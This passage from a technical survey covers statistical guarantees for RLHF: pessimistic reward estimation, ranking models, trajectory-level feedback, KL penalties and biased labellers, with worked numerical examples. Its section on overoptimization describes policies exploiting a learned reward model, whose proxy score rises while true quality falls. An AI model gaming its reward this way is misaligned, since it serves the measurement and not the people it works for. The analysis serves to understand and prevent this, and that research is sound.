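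The reference vector v keeps features that all responses share from inflating the penalty. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so with v = 0 the penalty on each can be arbitrarily large, even though the first weight can't affect the choice between them. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the shared feature and leaves a penalty of at most f. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data.

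This rule of thumb backfires on the paper's own counterexample. Action 2 takes part in every comparison, so its feature vector is the most common. With that vector as v, the learner scores each action by its lead over action 2. It can estimate the lead of action 1 well, but the leads of actions 3 and 4 depend on the result of a single comparison. A pessimistic learner that requires more than 73% confidence will always choose action 1 or 2 and lose at least 1 point, even when that result was correct. The greedy learner makes this mistake only 27% of the time. Theorem 3.2 remains true, but the coverage factor now grows like √n, so the bound no longer shrinks. Pessimism worked before because v = 0 happens to be the feature vector of action 3. When few comparisons link two groups of actions, a pessimistic learner chooses from the group that contains its baseline.

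Theorem 3.10 shows that, with more than six features and enough data, every method has a gap of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem where coverage is at most Λ. This lower bound matches the upper bound in d, n and Λ. The construction uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. Most comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, and only a fraction 2/Λ² are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 is slightly better than response 2 for some prompts and slightly worse for others, and the learner has too few comparisons involving response 1 to tell which. The theorem doesn't show that the factor κ is necessary, because the scores in the construction span a narrow range.

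### Rankings of several responses

Labellers often rank K responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. Zhu and colleagues assume the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks a response as best with probability proportional to e^score, then picks from the rest in the same way until all K are ranked. For three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, the correct ranking has probability 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49. When K = 2, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

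One way to estimate the weights is to maximize the probability of the full rankings. InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treated every pair as a separate comparison. The pairs aren't independent, since a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting "keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking".

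Both estimates still converge to the true weights in the directions that the data cover. Under Plackett–Luce, the chance that A ranks above B follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Each pair therefore gives correct evidence on average, and the dependence between pairs affects only the estimate's variance. The full-ranking estimate has lower variance for large n because it maximizes the correct joint likelihood, which gives the smallest possible asymptotic variance.

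The finite-sample bounds suggest the opposite. The bound for full rankings contains an extra factor of K², which is 16 for four responses and 81 for nine, and its slope constant is of order e^(4LB) instead of e^(2LB). Zhu and colleagues think their analysis of full rankings is loose. A result for a related problem supports them and suggests that more detailed rankings should help. In *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020), the learner chooses which items to show, and a ranking of the top m items cuts the number of rounds it needs by a factor of m.

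Zhu and colleagues' simulations agree with the asymptotic theory. They drew features and weights at random in three dimensions, with K = 4 and K = 9 and n again from 10 to 500. Both estimates converged, but the full-ranking estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9. The simulated labeller followed Plackett–Luce exactly, but people may not. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that ranking many responses places "a greater burden on annotators". Zhu and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options at a time.

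The ranking model also applies to learning from demonstrations, where an expert's trajectory counts as the top choice among all trajectories possible from the same start. The error bound then contains the number of possible trajectories as a factor. With two actions at each of 20 steps, that number is over a million.

### From single responses to trajectories

For episodes of H steps, Zhu and colleagues replace each response's features with the sum of the features along the trajectory. The estimation lemma and the pessimism theorem still hold with two changes.

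First, κ now grows exponentially with the horizon, like e^(2HLB). The printed Lemma 5.1 omits this term, though the proof contains it. With H = 10 and LB = 0.5, the printed formula gives a κ of about 2, but the correct value is about 22,000.

The other change is that the learner must know the transition probabilities. To rate a policy it has never run, it has to compute which states the policy would reach.

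Judges could also compare two actions in a given state by how well things would turn out if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The same estimation bound then holds, without H in the exponent, provided that these long-run values are linear in features of bounded length. Pessimism is harder to apply, though, because the comparisons reflect an action's value under optimal play, while a pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on its value under each policy it considers. Zhu and colleagues leave this problem open.

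### When verdicts on whole trajectories are enough

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the pessimistic approach from linear scores to general function classes, including scores that depend on the whole trajectory. Their learner can match any target policy that the data cover, with a polynomial number of samples. However, the coverage it needs can be demanding. They bound it by the ratio of each whole trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data. If the data come from uniformly random choices between two actions, a trajectory of H steps that the target policy always follows has probability 2^(−H) in the data. The ratio is then 2 at each single step but about a million over 20 steps.

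Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, need only the step-by-step ratio. They assume that the score is a sum of step rewards between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much smaller. With one state per step and two actions, a general score over 20 steps can involve a million unrelated numbers, while a sum involves at most 40. They also rely on an inequality that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie introduced in 2025 and Yuan and colleagues then improved. The inequality bounds a reward model's squared average error on the target policy by HC times its mean squared error on the trajectory totals in the data, where C is the largest step-by-step ratio.

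The OPAC algorithm alternates between two steps. It first looks for step rewards and a value function that fit the data but give the current policy the lowest possible value relative to the policy that generated the data. It then shifts the current policy towards actions with high values under this value function. It outputs a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

Ren and Xie first consider data in which each trajectory carries a noisy label of its total score. OPAC's gap is then of order H²√(C/n), so H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough for a gap of ε. They also prove that some problems need H⁴/ε² trajectories even with two actions, C at most 2 and a deterministic environment. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε², so labelling only the total score requires about H times as many trajectories. For ten steps and a target gap of 1 point, the requirement rises from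 1,000 trajectories to 10,000, ignoring constants.

For preferences, OPAC fits the step rewards by logistic regression, and Ren and Xie report the same dependence on H and C "up to preference-model constants". Those constants can be large because they depend on the range of total scores, which grows with H. If totals can differ by 10 and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model used here, the constants multiply the number of comparisons by about 44,000. This is still an improvement on Zhu and colleagues' bound, because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to κ rather than κ², which is nearly half a billion in this case. Their proof allows for the same amount of noise in every verdict, although a nearly certain verdict has very little.

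Efficient learning can be impossible when the score isn't a sum over steps. Ren and Xie's main example is a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds, such as a proof in which each line must be correct. They show that for some such tasks, any learner with at most 2^(H−2) labelled trajectories has an expected loss of at least 1/8, again with C at most 2 and a deterministic environment. For 30 steps, that is about 270 million trajectories. If the data come from random choices between a right and a wrong action at each step, nearly every trajectory fails, and a failure doesn't reveal which steps were wrong. Preferences based on the same outcomes can't help, because a comparison of two failures is equally likely to favour either one.

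How bad this is in practice depends on the policy that generated the data. If that policy gets each step right 95% of the time, about 36% of its 20-step trajectories succeed, so the learner has plenty of successes to study. Ren and Xie also identify a class of scores between plain sums and the all-success rule for which a polynomial number of trajectories is enough. This result requires the learner to know the rule that combines the steps, and that rule must preserve enough information about each step, both in the final outcome and in a planner's step-by-step calculations.

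*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that one explicit form of pessimism, which penalizes a policy by how much the plausible reward functions and environment models disagree, is computationally intractable for general function classes.

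## What the guarantees assume and what that means for RLHF

Developers who tune language models seldom compute the pessimistic scores that Zhu and colleagues recommend. They usually use the reward model's scores unadjusted and add a KL penalty to keep the tuned model close to the original. This changes the objective, so the theorem about pessimism does not directly apply.

### The KL penalty makes greedy learning safer

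With the penalty, the learner maximizes

J(π) = s(π) − KL(π‖π₀)/η

The reference policy π₀ is normally the model before RLHF. KL(π‖π₀) is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over the responses that π produces. A larger η means a weaker penalty.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a greedy learner does well on this objective without pessimism offline or optimism online. It assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1. Under the best policy for any such score function s, the probability of a response a is proportional to π₀(a)·e^(ηs(a)), so it differs from π₀(a) by at most a factor of e^η. At η = 1, a response with a 1% chance under π₀ can reach at most 2.7%, however badly the learner overrates it.

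The penalty also makes small errors cheap. Without it, the learner switches completely to whichever response looks best, and errors of 0.01 in the scores can cost up to 0.02. With it, the policy changes smoothly with the scores, and the loss in J is at most η times the average squared error, or 0.0001η here. Squared errors shrink like 1/n, so a gap of ε takes about 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε². The offline theorem asks for

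n ≥ 6η·e^(2η+1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε

where N is the number of candidate score functions. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between a pair's probability when π₀ produces both responses and its probability in the data.

In the online setting, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, again with a factor of e^η. Each round compares a response from the current policy with one from π₀, but the regret counts only the current policy. Under Pacchiano and colleagues' definition, which counts both policies, regret would generally grow linearly because π₀ never improves.

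This is consistent with the four-action example, where greedy choice fails at any sample size. Action 4 never appears in that dataset, so C is infinite if π₀ ever chooses it. Action 3 appears only once, so if π₀ chooses action 3 but not action 4, C grows in proportion to n and the learner never has enough data to satisfy the theorem.

The penalized optimum is also an easier target than the best policy. Its expected score can fall short of the best response's by up to log(1/p)/η, where p is that response's probability under π₀. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 requires η of about 138, which makes e^(2η) about 10^120. Wu and colleagues' simulations use η = 1 and six actions, so they don't test the effect of such a large factor. In those simulations, the greedy learner had slightly higher regret than the optimistic one.

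### Where pessimism still helps

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out how much a pessimistic learner can gain when there are S prompts with A responses each and the data are numerical rewards for responses that π₀ produced. Let C* be the largest ratio between a response's probability under the penalized optimum and under π₀. The pessimistic learner's gap is of order ηSAC*/n when η is below √(n/(SAC*)), and of order √(SAC*/n) when η is larger. They prove matching lower bounds, so with a weak penalty every method again needs about 1/ε² samples.

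Wu and colleagues' greedy bound has e^η where the pessimistic bound has C*. The ratio C* can itself come close to e^η, but it can't exceed 1/p if p is the smallest probability that π₀ gives any response. Suppose that one response scores 1 and has a 1% chance under π₀, while all others score 0:

| η | e^η | C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 148 | 60 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 485 million | 100 |

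So pessimism improves the bounds a great deal when the penalty is weak but only a little when it is strong. Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy learning needs the exponential factor, and with better coverage it may not. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a greedy regret bound that grows only linearly with η and logarithmically with time, for any strongly convex penalty. It assumes that the available responses cover every direction in feature space. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) achieves an error of order 1/n offline without pessimism, for preferences that no single score explains. The data must cover every pairing of the equilibrium policy with an opponent.

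The form of the penalty also affects how far the policy can move from π₀. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies KL(π₀‖π), which mainly penalizes the learner for abandoning responses that π₀ gives. Unlike the usual penalty, it doesn't keep the policy's probabilities within a fixed factor of π₀'s. If one response scores 1 and the rest 0, then at η = 2 the optimal policy chooses that response about half the time, however rare it is under π₀. Under the usual penalty, the response's probability could rise by a factor of at most 7.4. The paper's pessimistic algorithm still needs only about 1/ε samples, and the data need to cover only the optimal policy.

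For tasks with many steps, Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that a pessimistic method is nearly optimal when the penalty weight 1/η is at least 1.4 times the effective horizon. This penalty is so strong that the best policy can at most roughly double any action's probability at a given step. For weaker penalties, Liu's general guarantee has an extra factor of the horizon. Like Ji and colleagues, Liu assumes observed rewards. Comparisons reveal less than observed rewards do, so these results may overstate what RLHF can achieve.

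### Optimizing away from the data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tuned language models against a learned reward model and used a second, fixed reward model in place of human judgement. As training went on, the learned model's score kept rising, while the second model's score rose and then fell. Zhu and colleagues connect this overoptimization with the failure of greedy choice in their example.

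It can happen even with a KL penalty and good coverage of the best response. Suppose that π₀ gives one good response half the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,000 poor ones. The good response succeeds 80% of the time and each poor one 10%. A learner sees 1,000 responses from π₀, each marked as a success or a failure. About 500 of them are the good response, but most poor responses appear once or not at all, and about 31 have a perfect record by luck. A greedy learner that scores unseen responses as 0 then gets these average results:

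| η | Estimated success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 45% |
| 5 | 80% | 73% |
| 10 | 84% | 67% |
| 20 | 93% | 36% |
| 30 | 99% | 15% |

At η = 30, the learner gives 93% of its probability to the lucky responses. Wu and colleagues' theorem still holds, but it requires far more than 1,000 samples because there are 1,001 unrelated scores to learn and the requirement includes a factor of e^(2η).

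Ji and colleagues' pessimistic rule avoids this problem. At 95% confidence, it lowers the good response's estimate from 0.80 to about 0.51 and subtracts 6.5 from any estimate based on a single observation. The learner then chooses the good response more than 99% of the time whenever η is at least 5. Liu proves more generally that when the penalty is weak and one state has many rarely tried actions, the greedy estimate can lose a constant fraction of the achievable total, while the pessimistic estimate does not.

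Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a rough substitute for pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. But for a given η, the penalty does not depend on the number of comparisons, and it treats a well-tested response no better than an untested one that is equally likely under π₀. Liu cites an argument by Huang and colleagues (2024) that the KL penalty does not prevent overoptimization when the data cover only a single good policy. Huang and colleagues replace it with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Moving all probability to a response that has probability 1/1000 under π₀ gives a KL divergence of 6.9 but a χ² divergence of 999. The χ² penalty reflects statistical uncertainty better, because the variance of a response's estimated score also grows in proportion to its rarity.

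Good accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee low regret either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can have a low average error while the policy optimized against it has high regret, even with regularization. If the model scores a response one point too high, and that response makes up one in 10,000 of the test data, the error adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. A policy optimized for the highest score may still choose that response every time.

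A sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret. For a response with probability 0.0001, a mean squared error below 0.000001 would keep the error on that response below 0.1. But language models produce much rarer responses. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. No dataset can cover such responses one by one, so the reward model has to generalize from similar ones.

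### Features that change during training

In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, the reward model generalizes through fixed features φ, so the learner fits only the model's last layer. They note that InstructGPT's developers could also train the rest of the network, which changes the features.

An appendix to their paper covers this case. Their Theorem A.2 allows the score to be a nonlinear function of the parameters and bounds the estimation error by

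C·√( κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + (κα₂ + α₁α₂B)·B² )

The formula omits a small regularization term. B limits the length of the parameter vector, α₁ limits how fast the score changes with the parameters, and α₂ limits how fast that rate changes. In a linear model, α₂ is zero and the second term disappears. Otherwise, the second term stays constant as n grows. If C, B and α₁ are all 1, scores lie between −1 and 1, and α₂ is only 0.01, the bound never falls below 0.32.

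This floor may come from the proof rather than the problem. Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters minimize the expected loss even for nonlinear scores, and they leave open whether a bound that shrinks to zero exists. But other parameters may fit the data equally well, and training may not find the minimum. The theorem also measures error with gradients taken at the true parameters. The learner doesn't know these parameters, so a pessimistic learner would need an approximation to compute its penalty.

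Wu and colleagues avoid derivatives by assuming that the true score is one of N candidate functions. The number of comparisons in their bound grows in proportion to log N, which is about 11 billion for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters. A bound that counts possible networks doesn't explain why reward models trained on far less data, such as InstructGPT's, can be useful.

### Labels that lean the same way

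All these results also assume that the labels are right on average, meaning that the judge errs at random with the probabilities that the model prescribes. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* relaxes this assumption. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. A source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal judge's, but the differences for each source must add up to at most ω over all episodes.

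Regret here means the lost probability of beating the reference policy, according to the ideal judge. When the learner knows the environment, regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the dimension of the problem. No algorithm can do much better, because the lower bound is of order max(√(K/M), ω). When the environment is unknown, learning the transitions adds a √K term.

With 10,000 episodes and four sources, the random-noise term is 50. If each source is off by one percentage point on average, ω is 100, twice the noise term. Going from four sources to 400 would cut the noise term to 5 but leave ω at 100.

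In the proof of the lower bound, one of two actions is better by a margin of ω/K, but the sources label at random instead of reporting which one. The labels have the same distribution whichever action is better, so the learner picks the wrong action half the time on average and has regret of about ω/2.

A learner that treats biased labels as unbiased can do much worse. For a standard optimistic method, the paper constructs a case with regret of order min(ω√K, K). In the example above, that is 10,000, the maximum possible loss. The proposed algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to the comparisons it is most uncertain about. However, it needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and its guarantee can fail if the true ω exceeds that bound.

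In RLHF, persistent errors are the most worrying. If labellers favour long answers by five percentage points wherever length differs, ω grows in proportion to the number of such comparisons. When ω grows in proportion to K, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero. Collecting more labels from the same people would give a more precise estimate of their biased preferences but would not remove the bias.

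Labellers sometimes disagree because they want different things, not because one of them has made an error. The general preference models of Wu and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues don't assume that a single score explains the labellers' choices, and they allow cyclic preferences. But they define success by the labellers' preferences, so they can't correct a bias the labellers share.

### Putting numbers into the bounds

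Suppose every assumption holds. In the four-action example there are three features of length at most √2 and weights of length at most 2. How many comparisons does Zhu and colleagues' estimation lemma need for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence? The paper doesn't give its universal constant, so take it to be 1:

| Calculation | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Lemma as printed (κ ≈ 19) | about 200,000 |
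| Lemma with the κ from its proof (κ ≈ 288) | about 50 million |
| Ordinary 95% margin of error for the second weight | about 1,500 |
| Ordinary standard error of 0.1 for the second weight | about 400 |

The last two rows use the usual large-sample formula for logistic regression. They cover only the second weight, but that weight accounts for most of the error the lemma measures because nearly all the comparisons probe it.

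Most of the difference comes from κ. The proof allows for score differences of up to 5.7, but actions 1 and 2 differ by only 0.1, where one over the slope is about 4. The proof also squares κ, while the ordinary formula uses one over the slope unsquared. Neither calculation includes the coverage factor, so even 50 million comparisons wouldn't make the greedy policy safe in this example.

The formulas are useful mainly for seeing how data requirements change. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons in the unpenalized problem and about twice as many under a strong KL penalty. The formulas can't certify a particular language model, because nobody knows the range of its true scores, how well the data cover its responses or how far its labellers deviate from the ideal. A direct test needs fewer assumptions. A thousand fresh comparisons between the final model and its predecessor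 are enough to estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points, whatever the features or network size. The estimate applies only to the prompts and judges in the test, and it includes any bias the judges share.
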